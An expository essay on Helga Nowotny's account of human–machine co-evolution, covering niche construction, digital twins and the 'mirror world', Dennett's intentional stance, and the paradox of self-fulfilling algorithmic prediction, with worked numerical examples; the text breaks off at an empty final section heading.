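# Helga Nowotny on the co-evolution of humans and digital machines

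## Helga Nowotny and her idea of co-evolution

Helga Nowotny is an Austrian sociologist of science who argues that humans and the digital machines they build are changing each other, in a process that has no goal and that nobody fully controls. She calls this process co-evolution, a term from biology for the way two species each change under selection by the other. Nowotny applies it to people on one side and computers, robots, algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) on the other.

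Nowotny is professor emerita at ETH Zurich in science and technology studies (STS), the study of how researchers work and how science and society affect each other. She helped found the European Research Council, the European Union's funding body for basic research, and later became its president. She also chairs the scientific advisory board of the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, an institute for the study of systems with many interacting parts. The curriculum vitae in Complexity Science Hub's *Helga Nowotny* (2023) includes a foreign membership of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences and an honorary doctorate from Oxford.

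Before she turned to AI, Nowotny wrote mainly about time and uncertainty. According to HKW's *Eigenzeit Revisited* (2015), a Berlin arts centre's notice of a later lecture, her study *Eigenzeit* (1989; roughly "time of one's own") countered the regime of acceleration and uniform intervals with the idea that people make time themselves. In *The Cunning of Uncertainty* (2015), she urged readers to embrace an uncertain future. *In AI We Trust* (Nowotny, 2021) joins the two interests within the framework of co-evolution.

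### What she claims

In *La fe en la inteligencia artificial*, the Spanish edition of the same book, Nowotny (2022) defines co-evolution as a mutual interdependence in the making, with flexible adaptations on both sides. She soon adds that we have no idea where the journey leads or how it will end.

Nowotny defines the two partners more exactly in *Die KI sei mit euch*, the 2023 German edition. She describes humans as a provisional result of biological evolution, and the things and processes they have created as products of cultural evolution, led by science and technology. She leaves open whether their co-evolution will lead to a symbiosis.

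Cultural evolution is change in the knowledge, tools and institutions that people pass on through learning rather than genes. In *Between the mud and the sky*, the opening of the first chapter of *In AI We Trust*, Nowotny says that humans have used it to overtake their own biological evolution, a point she repeats in a 2022 book chapter. Cultural evolution is faster because a useful tool can cross a continent within a few years, while a useful gene passes only from parents to children. But she thinks people are still subject to biology. They age and die like other organisms, and some inherited traits that once helped them survive now do harm.

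The third text, Nowotny (2025), in *Bringing back friction*, is an essay on AI in research that widens the scope of co-evolution to every human interaction with AI. It also contains her plainest statement about direction: "Evolution has no telos, and the outcome remains open." (A telos is a built-in end.) She grants that people continue to pursue goals within the process and that machines carry out the functions designers gave them, but argues that these purposes do not add up to a purpose of the whole.

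Despite what her vocabulary might suggest, Nowotny neither predicts a merger of humans and machines nor thinks of the machines as independent beings. She treats transhumanism, the hope of leaving the body behind, as a new form of the old dream of immortality. In the 2025 essay, she writes that AI "cannot exist without us", and she calls it speculation whether machines will one day do without human design and maintenance.

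### Building a niche and adapting to it

Nowotny uses the biological concept of niche construction to explain how this mutual change comes about. Many organisms alter their surroundings and so change the conditions in which they and their descendants live. The usual textbook example is a beaver dam; Nowotny mentions worms and octopuses. In the first chapter, she argues that humans have always done the same, but now increasingly do so with digital technology.

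The resulting digital niche is an environment of data, devices and networks inside the natural one. Nowotny's examples include satellites, maps of the ground beneath cities, records of how energy and people move through megacities, and jellyfish fitted with tiny sensors that measure ocean acidity. Extending the digital niche also changes the natural environment, because manufacturers need some forty chemical elements to make smartphones, sensors and other devices, and cloud computing uses a great deal of energy.

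People must adapt to the niche they have built. In *On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms*, her own overview of the book, Nowotny notes that humans have adapted to new situations many times before but now have to come to terms with a technology of their own making. In private life, people get used to devices that they treat almost as relatives, which she calls "digital others". Institutions such as courts, insurers, unemployment offices and schools adapt too. They use algorithms to sort the people they deal with and then begin to align themselves with the results, often without noticing the consequences.

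The machines change in turn. People trade personal data for convenience, and companies use the data to develop further products. Users also do things with a product that nobody planned. Nowotny stresses this in the German preface, where she says that users have repeatedly redefined applications to suit their needs and invented new ones. So the next round of development starts with different habits and a different stock of data.

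Search engines are a simple example of co-evolution, though not one of Nowotny's. An engine ranks web pages partly by how people write and link them. Site owners see which pages rank high and rewrite their own to match. The engineers then find that their old signals no longer separate good pages from bad ones, so they revise the ranking, and the owners rewrite again. After some years, both the web and the engine look quite unlike what either group set out to make.

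Nowotny connects the mechanism to the hypothesis that humans domesticated themselves. Domesticated animals are tamer than their wild ancestors because breeders kept the tame ones. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, humans did something similar to themselves as groups came to favour cooperative members over violent ones. In the introduction to *In AI We Trust*, Nowotny suggests that humans may have become something like a self-domesticating species, one that learns to value cooperation or at least to curb its aggression, and that this capacity could now extend to digital machines. The book's last chapter takes up the theme, moving from the coronavirus pandemic to "the domestication of work" and then to self-domestication.

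Extending the argument to machines is the weak step. In the evolutionary account, cooperation is beneficial because members of a group can reward and punish one another. A navigation program has nothing to gain or lose, and someone who "cooperates" with it may only be complying with the company that runs it. In *About coevolution of humans and intelligent machines*, Amedeo Santosuosso (2021) builds on the same two ideas, self-domestication and niche construction, but goes further than Nowotny. He treats intelligent machines as fellow inhabitants of the ecological niche that humans share with other animals, while for Nowotny they are closer to being part of what humans have built.

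### Technology as a product of society

If people and machines shape each other, it makes little sense to describe technology as acting on society from outside. Nowotny took this view from STS long before she wrote about AI. In the introduction, she says that technology alone never brings about social change as an external force. Technologies come out of social, cultural and economic conditions, and people take them up selectively. Their benefits are never equally distributed, and rapid technological change deepens existing inequalities. In her lecture slides *AI as an Agent of Change*, Nowotny (2023) writes that technologies shape societies and are shaped by them. Her comparison there is with the printing press, the subject of a classic study by the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein.

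Nowotny's view rules out technological determinism, the popular position that machines develop by their own logic and society can only adjust. It also rules out another popular position, that a technology is a neutral tool that does whatever its owners intend. Nowotny counters this second position by pointing to unintended consequences, which she thinks accompany every technology.

Nowotny sometimes sounds as though she sees digitalisation as an outside force. In the German preface she writes that, eighty years after it began, nothing can now stop its acceleration. IIASA, an institute for systems analysis near Vienna, words this more carefully in its summary of her October 2025 lecture. It describes the acceleration as the "seemingly overwhelming" consequence of a co-evolution with technologies that people themselves created. On that reading, the pressure on any one person, firm or government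 is real, but it comes from the combined actions of all of them.

Nowotny often writes that humanity has embarked on this path, but she knows that humanity did not choose it together. The 2025 essay says that 90 per cent of the funding for AI research comes from private sources and that the direction of AI cannot be left to a few large corporations. Even when a process has no overall goal, some of the people in it can have far more influence on its course than others. The term co-evolution does not convey this inequality by itself, so Nowotny has to draw on her sociology to account for it.

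### Does it meet the biological test?

Nowotny draws freely on biological language. She writes of niches, domestication and robots "mutating" into our significant others, and the German preface refers to GPT-4's "co-species". It is fair to ask how much of their biological meaning these terms keep in her usage.

Evolution by natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring inherit the variations, and that the variations affect who leaves more offspring. Co-evolution requires all of this on both sides, with each partner exerting selection on the other. In 1980 the ecologist Daniel Janzen wrote a short letter against loose use of the term. The Molecular Ecologist's *Don’t ask “When is it coevolution?” — ask “How is it coevolution?”* (2023) recounts that he mostly described what does not count as co-evolution. Two species may fit each other well without having co-evolved, because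 the fit may have existed before they interacted and made the interaction possible. Showing that a host exerts selection on its parasites is not enough either, unless someone has also shown that the parasites exert selection on the host.

Nowotny's case meets this standard fairly well for machines. Programs vary, programmers copy and modify old code, and buyers decide which versions last. She speaks of the "social selection" of new technologies.

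The problem with reading "co-evolution" literally is on the human side. Nowotny's argument does not depend on whether people who get on well with computers have more children. Dairy farming (again not her example) shows what a literal case would look like, in which a cultural niche changes human heredity. Once herders kept cattle for milk, people whose genes let them digest milk as adults had an advantage, and over thousands of years those genes spread. Eighty years, or about three generations, is too short for digital technology to have had a similar effect.

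One could instead apply the test at the level of culture. Ways of working that suit the machines would then spread at the expense of ways that do not, and machines that suit those ways of working would spread in turn. This would qualify as a theory of selection in both directions, but Nowotny does not say what units people copy or what would count as one unit outcompeting another. Her "flexible adaptations" also include adjustments that a single person makes in an afternoon, which a biologist would call learning rather than evolution.

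Nowotny's co-evolution is therefore an analogy, and a legitimate one. Economists, archaeologists and geographers have applied the term to institutions, technologies and beliefs for decades, and biologists themselves speak of "diffuse" co-evolution when many species influence one another at once. The analogy keeps the ideas that influence runs in both directions and that the process has no goal. But it is much harder to disprove than the biological claim, because almost any history of a tool will show people and the tool adjusting to each other.

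### A literal version and a measurable one

Edward A. Lee, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, defends a position that Nowotny approaches but does not adopt. Rorotoko's *The Coevolution* (2020), Lee's summary of his book, describes humans as the sources of mutation in a Darwinian evolution of technology. The technologies that procreate most effectively survive, and they shape the humans who then mutate them again. Lee rejects what he calls "digital creationism", the belief that engineers design technology from the top down.

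In lecture slides, Lee illustrates the idea with a remark by the French philosopher Alain about fishing boats. Boatbuilders copy the boats that come back, so one could say that the sea fashions the boats by destroying the bad ones. In Lee's version, the users are the sea, but technology also shapes them. He says in Rorotoko that a program's success depends less on technical excellence than on its ability to "go viral", and that the surrounding culture affects the outcome more than all the deliberate decisions of software engineers.

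Lee's account has an advantage over Nowotny's because it could turn out to be false. Evidence that technical quality or the designers' intentions predict a product's spread better than its power to attract and hold users would count against it. The obvious objection is that software changes, unlike mutations, are made with foresight. A programmer has a purpose in mind, tries out a change, and discards most of the bad versions before anyone else sees them. Lee can answthat programmers can foresee what happens only up to the launch. That seems right for social media, but much less so for, say, aircraft control software, which has to meet a specification before anyone may fly with it.

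Lee also compares digital technology with an emerging form of life, which he expects to be the most controversial idea in the book. In *Homo ex machina*, a review of the German translation of the book's last two chapters, Kubes (2024) finds cautious optimism in Lee's view that the digital extension of the mind is a logical continuation of evolution. Nowotny leaves open whether it is. Lee and Nowotny also differ over control. Lee thinks it possible that humans never really had it, while Nowotny, who devotes much of her work to the illusion of control, still insists that only humans can answer for what happens.

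Dino Pedreschi and colleagues, in *Human-AI Coevolution* (2025), take a third approach that mostly leaves Darwin aside. They use "co-evolution" to mean that humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other, and they look for it mainly in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, products or posts. Users' choices produce data, the data train the model, and the model influences the next choices.

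A toy calculation, not taken from Pedreschi or Nowotny, shows why such a loop matters. Suppose a music service has two songs, each with one play so far, and listeners who enjoy both equally. The service offers each new listener one song, with a probability equal to that song's share of past plays, and the listener accepts it. After 100 more plays, every possible split between the songs is equally likely. In 22 of the 101 possible splits, one song has at least 90 of the new plays, so the chance of such a lopsided result is about 22 per cent. If the service tossed a fair coin each time, the chance would be practically zero. The loop can therefore make one song dominate even though listeners don't prefer it and nobody at the service chose it.

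This kind of feedback doesn't require genes or a struggle between lineages, and it fits Nowotny's definition better than the Darwinian model does. Researchers can also test it by withholding a recommendation system from some of a platform's users and comparing them with the rest, which they can't do with whole societies over eighty years.

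## Digital twins and the mirror world

A recommender system uses a crude copy of each user, which the company builds from past choices. In "Welcome to the Mirror World", the second chapter of *In AI We Trust*, Nowotny discusses a world in which such copies cover more and more of physical and social life. People look into this mirror world to find out what is happening outside it, and then act in the outside world based on what they see.

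The chapter goes from the making of the mirror world to the "digital others" people meet there, and ends with what Nowotny calls identity anxieties. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld, reviewing Nowotny's book, writes that the mirror world is made up of smart devices, RFID chips (tags that identify an object by radio), avatars, games, virtual reality and social media. In Herzfeld's summary, it helps people decide what to do in the real world and so extends their reach, but it also exposes them to more surveillance and blurs their sense of who they are, individually and as groups.

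The benefit and the harm often have the same cause. A navigation app (not Nowotny's example) can show a driver the traffic jam ahead only because the phones of drivers stuck in it transmit their positions.

### Who looks at whom

The term "mirror world" goes back to *Mirror Worlds*, which the American computer scientist David Gelernter published in 1991, thirty years before Nowotny's book. Holmes (2026), in *The Sprawling Disconnect of Mirror Worlds*, summarizes the book's core idea as computers creating miniature images of real institutions, so that individuals could find their way around systems too large to see into. Interactive diagrams would make bureaucracies transparent, and citizens could then govern them democratically. Nowotny mentions neither Gelernter nor the term in her overview of her book.

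In Nowotny's mirror world, institutions mostly observe citizens, the reverse of what Gelernter described. In her overview, she predicts that satellites and sensors will soon be able to monitor and map almost everything that happens on the planet, and she names large corporations as the main owners of digital technology. The same database could support either kind of observation, depending on who is allowed to search it.

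openDemocracy's *The “future needs wisdom”*, a review that applies the book to the COVID-19 pandemic, quotes Nowotny's description of a society in which we "cannot stop staring at ourselves". The reviewer's main example is the effective reproduction number, the average number of people to whom one infected person passes the virus. Nobody can observe this number. Epidemiologists infer it from deaths and hospital admissions, and the reviewer concludes that it expresses a social convention rather than a natural fact. That goes too far, because the infections really happened and their average had some value whether or not anyone could measure it. But governments did consult the estimate when they decided on restrictions, so a figure that existed only in the mirror helped to shape the epidemic it described.

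### How a digital twin works

The most exact copies in the mirror world are digital twins, which are computer models of a particular thing, place or person that are kept up to date with data from the original. Wagg, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *The philosophical foundations of digital twinning*, trace the idea to NASA's Apollo programme, whose engineers used physical duplicates. The term came later, from the management of industrial products over their lifetimes. According to Noema's *A Digital Twin Might Just Save Your Life*, firms are now copying trains, airports and oil fields, and there have been attempts to copy beaches and tomato plants.

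A reservoir behind a dam is a simple example, though not one of Nowotny's. Gauges measure the water level and the rain upstream. A model uses yesterday's level and the rain to calculate that the water should stand at 50.0 metres this morning, but the gauge reads 50.6. Neither figure is exactly right, so the software combines them, giving more weight to the more reliable one.

Suppose the model is typically off by 0.2 metres and the gauge by 0.1. The standard method uses the squares of these errors to move the estimate 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.1²), or 0.8, of the way from the model's figure to the gauge's. The new estimate is 50.0 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 50.48 metres, and the next forecast starts from there.

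So far the reservoir affects the model, but not the reverse. Engineers often call such a one-way copy a digital shadow. Now suppose tomorrow's forecast is above the safe level, so the operators open a gate. The water falls, and the gauge gives the model a reading that its own forecast helped bring about. Wagg and colleagues make this two-way coupling part of their definition of a digital twin.

The difference matters for Nowotny because she defines co-evolution as requiring adaptation on both sides. An engineer with a one-way copy can check the model's accuracy against the reservoir, because the model doesn't affect the reservoir. Once the operators act on the forecasts, this check becomes harder. If a predicted flood doesn't come, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right and prompted them to open the gate in time.

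Over the years, people and the model can change each other more deeply. People downstream may come to trust the forecasts and build closer to the river. An error would then do more damage, so the operators would need a more detailed model and more gauges.

Many so-called digital twins have no such return path. Freya Muir, a research coordinator for Future Earth and the European Space Agency, describes a digital twin in Future Earth's *How ‘Digital Twins’ Help Us Better Understand Earth* as a digital replica of an object or system. A detailed one-way copy would meet that description. It could be very useful, but whether it was part of a co-evolution would depend on what people did with it.

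### A twin of the Earth

No one can control the whole planet directly, so a digital twin of the Earth can act on it only through governments, firms and voters. One example, again not taken from Nowotny, is the European Union's Destination Earth project. According to participants' 2021 description in GESDA's *Building Digital Models to Navigate the 21st Century’s Ecological and Social Systems* (2022), the project aims to build a high-precision digital model of the Earth to monitor and simulate natural phenomena and related human activities. The European Commission, the European Space Agency and two European weather organisations had begun to explore such twins about two years earlier, starting with forestry and food systems.

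Sean Cleary, a strategy adviser who took part in the same discussion, gave the main reason for wanting a digital twin, which is that people cannot experiment at scale in the real world. For example, a ministry might be considering whether to restore the wetlands along a river. Its scientists could run the model many times with and without the wetlands, under the same range of weather, and compare the floods. If the ministry then restored the wetlands, satellites would record the altered landscape and the scientists would update the model. Completing this loop between the model and the landscape would take several years and require a political decision.

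This might not be a digital twin on a strict reading of the definition by Wagg and colleagues, which requires a connection over a network. But it fits Nowotny's account well, because she is interested in how institutions adjust to digital tools, and here an institution connects the model to the world.

A digital twin can affect the real world before anyone has run a simulation on it. CLICCS (2024), a climate research cluster at the University of Hamburg, reports on a study of the political risks of a digital twin of the Earth. According to the study, the mere prospect of safely testing geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, in a virtual environment could make its real-world development more likely. The study also warns that a small group of people would increasingly control political decisions. The first risk is plausible, but a simulation in which geoengineering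 caused severe droughts would give its opponents a strong argument.

The link between a digital twin and the real world can also fail. Neil Davies, an evolutionary geneticist, started building a digital copy of Mo'orea, an island near Tahiti, around 2013 to help its local government prepare for disasters. He told the GESDA discussion that the simulations "simply demonstrate how much we don't know". Mami Mizutori, then the United Nations' head of disaster risk reduction, added that even fantastic models will not work in communities that lack the knowledge to turn them into policy. In such places, the mirror world may grow for years with little effect on the real one.

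### Digital others

People easily mistake Nowotny's "digital others", such as chatbots, robots and avatars, for companions, but are unlikely to do so with the digital twin of a dam. To explain the mistake, Nowotny refers in her German preface to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance.

Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. Dennett's best-known example is a chess computer. Its opponent cannot follow the millions of steps in the program but can assume that it "wants" to protect its queen, and will often predict the next move correctly. The opponent could instead predict from the program's design, as people do with an alarm clock, or from the laws of physics, but for a good chess program both would take far too long.

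Nowotny uses the intentional stance, which Dennett defended as a strategy that works, mainly to explain a mistake. People say that a program thinks or knows something and forget that it is not another person who shares their use of language. In her view this blurs the difference between "us" and "them" and tempts people to credit the digital other with agency, the capacity to act for itself. Developers exploit the tendency by having chatbots say "I" and speak with feeling.

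Nowotny and Dennett can both be right, because Dennett's intentional stance predicts some things better than others. Someone who assumes that a chatbot wants to be helpful will predict many of its replies correctly. But that assumption doesn't help predict whether a confession will stay private, which depends on what the company stores and who can read it. Speech that sounds personal encourages users to apply the assumption to privacy too.

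Personal contact may also explain the ambivalence Nowotny describes, in which people chat happily with their devices but remain wary of the "techno-corporate complex" that produces them. In her introduction, she asks, without testing the idea, whether predictive algorithms persuade people so easily because they reach them as individuals, while the "digital system" seems impersonal.

Nowotny returned to the subject in Zurich in October 2023. The abstract in NOMIS Foundation's *Keynote by Helga Nowotny* begins with the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico's principle that we understand only what we make. She asks what happens if people no longer understand what they make. A partial answer, suggested by Dennett's distinction, is that when even the engineers cannot predict a machine's behaviour from its design, everyone has to fall back on treating it as though it had intentions,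 and the habit of seeing it as a companion is harder to avoid.

### Copies of persons

In the last part of her chapter, according to Reema Patel's *Nature* review *Reboot AI with human values* (2021), Nowotny contends that a mirror world in which every person has a digital counterpart affects how people see themselves in relation to others. She argues that they can no longer be sure whether they are looking at their authentic self or a fabricated one. Patel illustrates this with the harm that image-sharing sites reportedly do to teenage girls' mental health. The example only partly supports the claim, since a girl may feel worse because of other people's pictures without ever doubting which self is hers.

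The claim is easier to assess if we ask who made the copy. People write their own profiles and choose the photographs, so a profile may express how they would like to be. This fits the introduction to Nowotny's book, where she describes movement between a virtual, an imagined and a real self. But people usually cannot see, let alone edit, the copies that banks and advertisers make of them.

Nature's review also describes a case in which an institution's copy of a person briefly took that person's place. During the pandemic, the British authorities used an algorithm to predict pupils' exam results from past data, which led to a public outcry. A pupil who would have done unexpectedly well had no chance to show it. Such a pupil would hardly have doubted which self was authentic, but the authorities counted the copy's predicted performance instead of the pupil's own.

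Researchers can now also build digital twins of people with language models, the programs behind chatbots. They give the model a respondent's earlier survey answers and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. The accuracy of these twins is easy to misread. Suppose 70 per cent of the people in a survey answer yes to a question, and their twins say yes at random 70 per cent of the time. The twins' overall result will closely match the survey, but each twin will agree with its own original only by chance, in about 58 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

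A twin that always answered yes would be right about 70 per cent of the individuals, again without containing any information about them. To show that a twin captures a particular person, researchers therefore have to show that it beats the best guess for people in general. They also have to allow for inconsistency in people's own answers. If people who are asked the same question twice give the same answer only 80 per cent of the time, a twin that matches them in 75 per cent of cases is doing well.

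The difference between groups and individuals matters a great deal for Nowotny's argument. A pollster needs only the overall result, which twins might supply even if they are wrong about nearly half the people. An insurer or a court that used the same twins to assess individuals would misjudge many of them.

In the German preface, Nowotny extends the worry about the self to society. She asks how to avoid each person living in a "personalised" reality that is shaped by AI and that they cannot communicate to anyone else. This would be close to the opposite of a mirror world in Gelernter's sense, which would have given citizens a common picture to argue about.

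### Helbing's objection

This assumes the copies are good enough to be worth consulting. In *Digital Twins Lack Complexity Science*, the physicist Dirk Helbing (2023) doubts that they are when people are involved. He argues that a digital twin can look like a city without behaving like one. It tends to oversimplify social and cultural life and to leave out things that are hard to measure, such as friendship. Above all, it may miss patterns that emerge when many people respond to one another, such as the lanes that form when two crowds walk in opposite directions.

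One of Helbing's examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's work on segregation. In a simple version of his model, members of two groups are content if at least a third of their neighbours belong to their own group, and otherwise they move. Each move changes the mix in two neighbourhoods and may lead someone else to move. The city often ends up far more divided than any of its residents wanted. A twin with an accurate record of every resident's address and income could still fail to predict this, because the result depends on how residents react to each other.

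More data will not necessarily help. In the twelve statements he contributed to GESDA, Helbing points out that the possible interactions between a model's variables outnumber the variables by many orders of magnitude, however many variables it includes. With 1,000 variables, there are 499,500 pairs and over 166 million groups of three. He thinks it is easy to make an accurate twin of a material structure that changes little, but that an exact twin of life on Earth or of a human body will probably never exist.

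Helbing objects to digital twins that engineers build by feeding surveillance data into a learning program they cannot inspect, not to modelling in general. Schelling's model needs hardly any data, and Helbing says that simpler models sometimes predict better. Wagg and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that digital twins could capture emergent behaviour, which arises from interaction, if engineers assemble them from many models and data sets that influence one another. They also grant that such behaviour typically cannot be predicted from knowledge of the parts.

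Helbing's objection weakens the case for Nowotny's warning, quoted by Herzfeld, of a "closed and deterministic world run by efficient prediction machines". If digital twins of whole societies are as poor as Helbing thinks, the machines will not be that efficient and will still fail to predict some of what people do.

The objection strengthens her claim that the mirror and the world shape each other, because even an inaccurate copy can have effects. A city council that plans with a bad twin still changes the city. If the twin includes traffic but not chance meetings, the planners see a benefit in widening the road and no harm in removing the bench where neighbours used to talk. The city may then come to resemble its copy by losing what the copy left out.

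Helbing also recommends co-evolution, which is odd if Nowotny is right that it is already under way. At GESDA he called it probably a better strategy than optimising the world, because science cannot determine whether the goal should be income, life expectancy or something else. By co-evolution he means leaving room for people to organise themselves and take part in decisions. For Nowotny, a city that an algorithm optimised from above would also be co-evolving with its machines, because its residents would still adapt to them and find unplanned uses for them. Since her term covers both this city and the kind Helbing recommends, anyone who prefers his needs a further reason, such as the say it gives residents.

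## Prediction and control in systems that nobody fully steers

In a 2020 lecture, Nowotny described life in a "digital time machine" and asked who steers it.

The image grew out of Nowotny's older work on time. In *Eigenzeit* she argued that the line between present and future was dissolving, because new technologies kept bringing seemingly distant options into the present. In the introduction to her 2021 book, she goes further and says that the future has arrived. The machine runs on predictive algorithms, which find patterns in past data and use them to forecast events or behaviour. A woman who learns that she will probably develop diabetes in ten years may change her diet today.

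In *Helga Nowotny in Conversation with Elena Esposito* (2022), Nowotny and Esposito, a sociologist who studies algorithmic prediction, discuss how this machine seems to travel forwards but runs on data from the past because, as Nowotny says, the future has no data yet. This works well as long as the future resembles the past. Nowotny draws on complexity science to explain why it often does not.

### Non-linear and unpredictable

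Complex systems have emergent properties, such as the divided city in Schelling's model. They are also usually non-linear, meaning a change in input does not produce a proportional change in output. Nowotny says this is why they appear unpredictable or chaotic.

A small example, not Nowotny's, shows that the reason is incomplete. Let x be the size of an insect population as a share of the largest its habitat can hold. Suppose next year's share is always 4x(1 − x). More insects lay more eggs, but in a crowded year many starve, which the factor 1 − x represents. One population starts at 0.2 and another at 0.2001. After five years they are still close, at 0.585 and 0.581. After eleven years they are at 0.504 and 0.748, and after thirteen the first has almost died out while the second is at 0.743.

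With a 2 in place of the 4, the rule is still non-linear, since doubling x from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the result only from 0.18 to 0.32. But the population settles at 0.5 from any start between 0 and 1, so anyone could forecast where it settles without measuring the start. From 0.2 it goes to 0.32, 0.435, 0.492 and 0.4999, and a population that starts at 0.9 also settles at 0.5.

So non-linearity alone does not make a system unpredictable. The rule 4x(1 − x) is hard to predict because a small gap between two starting values roughly doubles each year, on average, until it is as large as the values themselves. Nowotny mentions this property, called sensitive dependence on initial conditions, when she discusses the butterfly whose wingbeat in the Amazon leads to a tornado in Texas. But she treats it as an illustration of non-linearity, although many non-linear systems lack it.

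Because of this doubling, measuring the first insect population ten times more precisely adds only about three years of useful forecasts. We can still predict that, from practically any start, the population will spend about one year in five below a tenth of its maximum size, though nobody can say far in advance which years those will be.

Nowotny is also interested in tipping points, at which a system shifts into a different state and may collapse. A shallow lake (again not her example) can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for decades and stay clear, because water plants hold the mud in place. Then a little more fertiliser lets algae block the light. The plants die, the mud rises, and the water stays murky even if the farmers go back to using the amount they used the year before.

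In her overview of the book, Nowotny hopes that AI can help people foresee such moments by modelling complex systems. Tipping points are hard to predict for programs that learn from past data, because all the lake's records come from the years when it was clear. Ecologists can sometimes tell that a tipping point is approaching because the lake tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances. A program could learn to look for that, but only if somebody knew or guessed that it mattered, or had records of other lakes that had already turned.

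### The weather and the virus

Nowotny counts better weather forecasts among the achievements of scientific prediction. Forecasters succeed even though the atmosphere is as sensitive to small differences as the first insect population, partly because they measure it afresh every few hours and start again before the errors have grown too large. They also run their models many times from slightly different starting values. If it rains in 30 of 50 runs, they can announce a 60 per cent chance of rain. Another advantage is that the forecast does not affect whether it rains.

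COVID-19 is her example of failure. She calls a pandemic a "known unknown", an event that experts expect without knowing when or where it will happen. Epidemiologists had warned of one for years. She says their own models and ordinary statistical reasoning were enough to do this without predictive algorithms, but "the warnings went unheard".

Once the pandemic had begun, researchers used deep learning, the method behind most current AI, to narrow a billion molecules of possible therapeutic value down to less than a few thousand. Forecasting the course of the pandemic was harder. Nowotny writes that no "quantitative data-fix" emerged, partly because good data were missing and a model given poor data is of little use. People may also change their behavior in response to a forecast, for example by staying at home when they read that infections will rise, whereas a prediction doesn't affect whether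 a molecule binds to a virus.

Nowotny attributes the lack of preparation to a gap between knowing and doing, which persists when people do not want to know or find reasons not to act. Short terms of office offer another, less psychological explanation. If the chance of a severe pandemic is 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in fifty years is about 64 per cent, so a country would be foolish not to prepare. Over a four-year term, the chance is only about 8 per cent. Even ministers who understand and believe the forecast may therefore choose to save the money, since more than nine times out of ten no severe pandemic will occur during their term.

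This supports her view that more accurate algorithms would not have solved the problem. It fits less well with her claim that people follow algorithms blindly. She notices the contrast and asks which predictions people believe and which they discard. The answer may depend partly on how much effort and money it takes to act on a prediction. Following a film recommendation takes one click, whereas acting on a pandemic warning requires a government to fill warehouses with masks that may rot there.

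### The paradox of prediction

The two cases lead to what Nowotny calls the paradox of prediction. People use AI to increase their control over the future, but its predictions can make them act as predicted, which reduces that control. She builds on an old idea in sociology, the "self-fulfilling prophecy". Robert Merton, with whom she studied at Columbia University, coined the term. His best-known example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money. Nowotny fears that algorithms' predictions can now become self-fulfilling across large parts of society.

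Computer scientists call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it predicts because people or institutions act on it. In an invented example, an agency publishes a weekly forecast of the percentage of households that will stock up on flour. Without a forecast, 20 per cent would do so. Every two percentage points in the forecast add one point to the outcome, because people worry about empty shelves. The outcome is therefore 20 plus half the forecast.

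The agency first forecasts 20 per cent, the figure from its past data, and 30 per cent of households stock up. It then forecasts 30 per cent, and 35 per cent stock up. A forecast of 35 per cent leads to 37.5 per cent. The error halves every week, and the forecasts approach 40 per cent, at which point the agency is exactly right (20 + 20 = 40). The forecast is then accurate only because the agency issued it, since the forecast itself causes half of the hoarding.

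In another town, 60 per cent of households would stock up without a forecast, but the prospect of long queues puts people off, so the outcome is 60 minus half the forecast. Correcting the forecast in the same way again leads to 40. An agency whose forecasts are always right may therefore have doubled the hoarding or cut it by a third, and it can't tell which from their accuracy. To find out, it would have to withhold the forecast from some neighbourhoods and compare them with the rest.

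Nowotny writes mainly about self-fulfilling predictions. Epidemic warnings, however, often help prevent what they predict, like the flood forecast that prompts the dam's operators to open a gate. Frightened people avoid one another, so the wave is smaller than forecast, and the public may be less willing to heed the next warning.

Both formulas in the flour example are linear. Nowotny presents complexity and the paradox of prediction together, but predictions can come to control people's behaviour even in a system simple enough to describe in one line.

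In her account, the prophecy comes true because people believe it. In a 2021 essay, Nowotny contrasts rule-based domains such as chess and Go with social behaviour, where people begin to credit algorithms with superhuman knowledge and forget that every prediction is only a probability. She tells Esposito that doctors often cannot explain what a probability means, and the patient goes home shattered. She adds that probabilities "never can tell you anything about one individual". This is too strong, because a patient with a 30 per cent risk of an illness has a better reason to go for check-ups than one with a 1 per cent risk, though neither learns whether they will get it.

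A prediction can also come true because others believe it, even if the person it concerns doesn't believe it or never hears of it. If a bank rates a borrower as risky and charges more interest, the extra cost makes default more likely.

In this case one party gains control and another loses it, which is perhaps unfair but hardly paradoxical. Nowotny habitually writes "we", which obscures the difference between the two parties. For a paradox, the same person would have to both gain and lose control, like someone who buys a sleep tracker to feel fitter, reads in the morning that the day will be bad, and then has a bad day.

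### A closed future in an unpredictable system

Nowotny warns that if people behave as predicted, they risk returning to a deterministic world in which the future is already set. Yet she also insists that the future is inherently uncertain and that no one can reliably predict complex systems.

In one sense these claims are compatible. The rule 4x(1 − x) involves no chance, so the insects' future is fully determined, but nobody can predict it without measuring the starting population perfectly. Nowotny, however, uses determinism to mean a worldview, and she tells Esposito that the danger is a relapse into it. For most of history, she says, people believed that gods or higher powers had settled their fate, and she regards the idea of an open future as one of humanity's greatest social inventions. A society could lose that idea and stop trying to shape its future even though the future remained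 open.

Nowotny's history is too neat, as one of her own examples shows. In her 2021 essay, she describes diviners in ancient China who held cattle bones or turtle shells over a fire and read the cracks. People consulted oracles to learn their destiny or to decide what to do, and asking for advice on a decision makes sense only if the decision can change something. Esposito, who has compared algorithms with divination, allows for this mixture. She says that the predicted future and the open future clash and that people need both.

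If behaviour itself becomes more uniform, as Nowotny also claims it will, the system as a whole can become more erratic. Suppose a thousand investment funds use the same program, which sells whenever prices fall by 5 per cent. Anyone who knows the program can then predict each fund perfectly. But a minor scare that pushes prices down by 5 per cent makes all of them sell at once, and the market falls much further than the scare would justify. With a thousand different programs, some funds would have bought. The danger may therefore be less a closed future than sudden lurches that nobody wanted. Nowotny mentions automated trading as a field where predictive algorithms dominate, but doesn't draw this conclusion.

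### Whose control, and of what?

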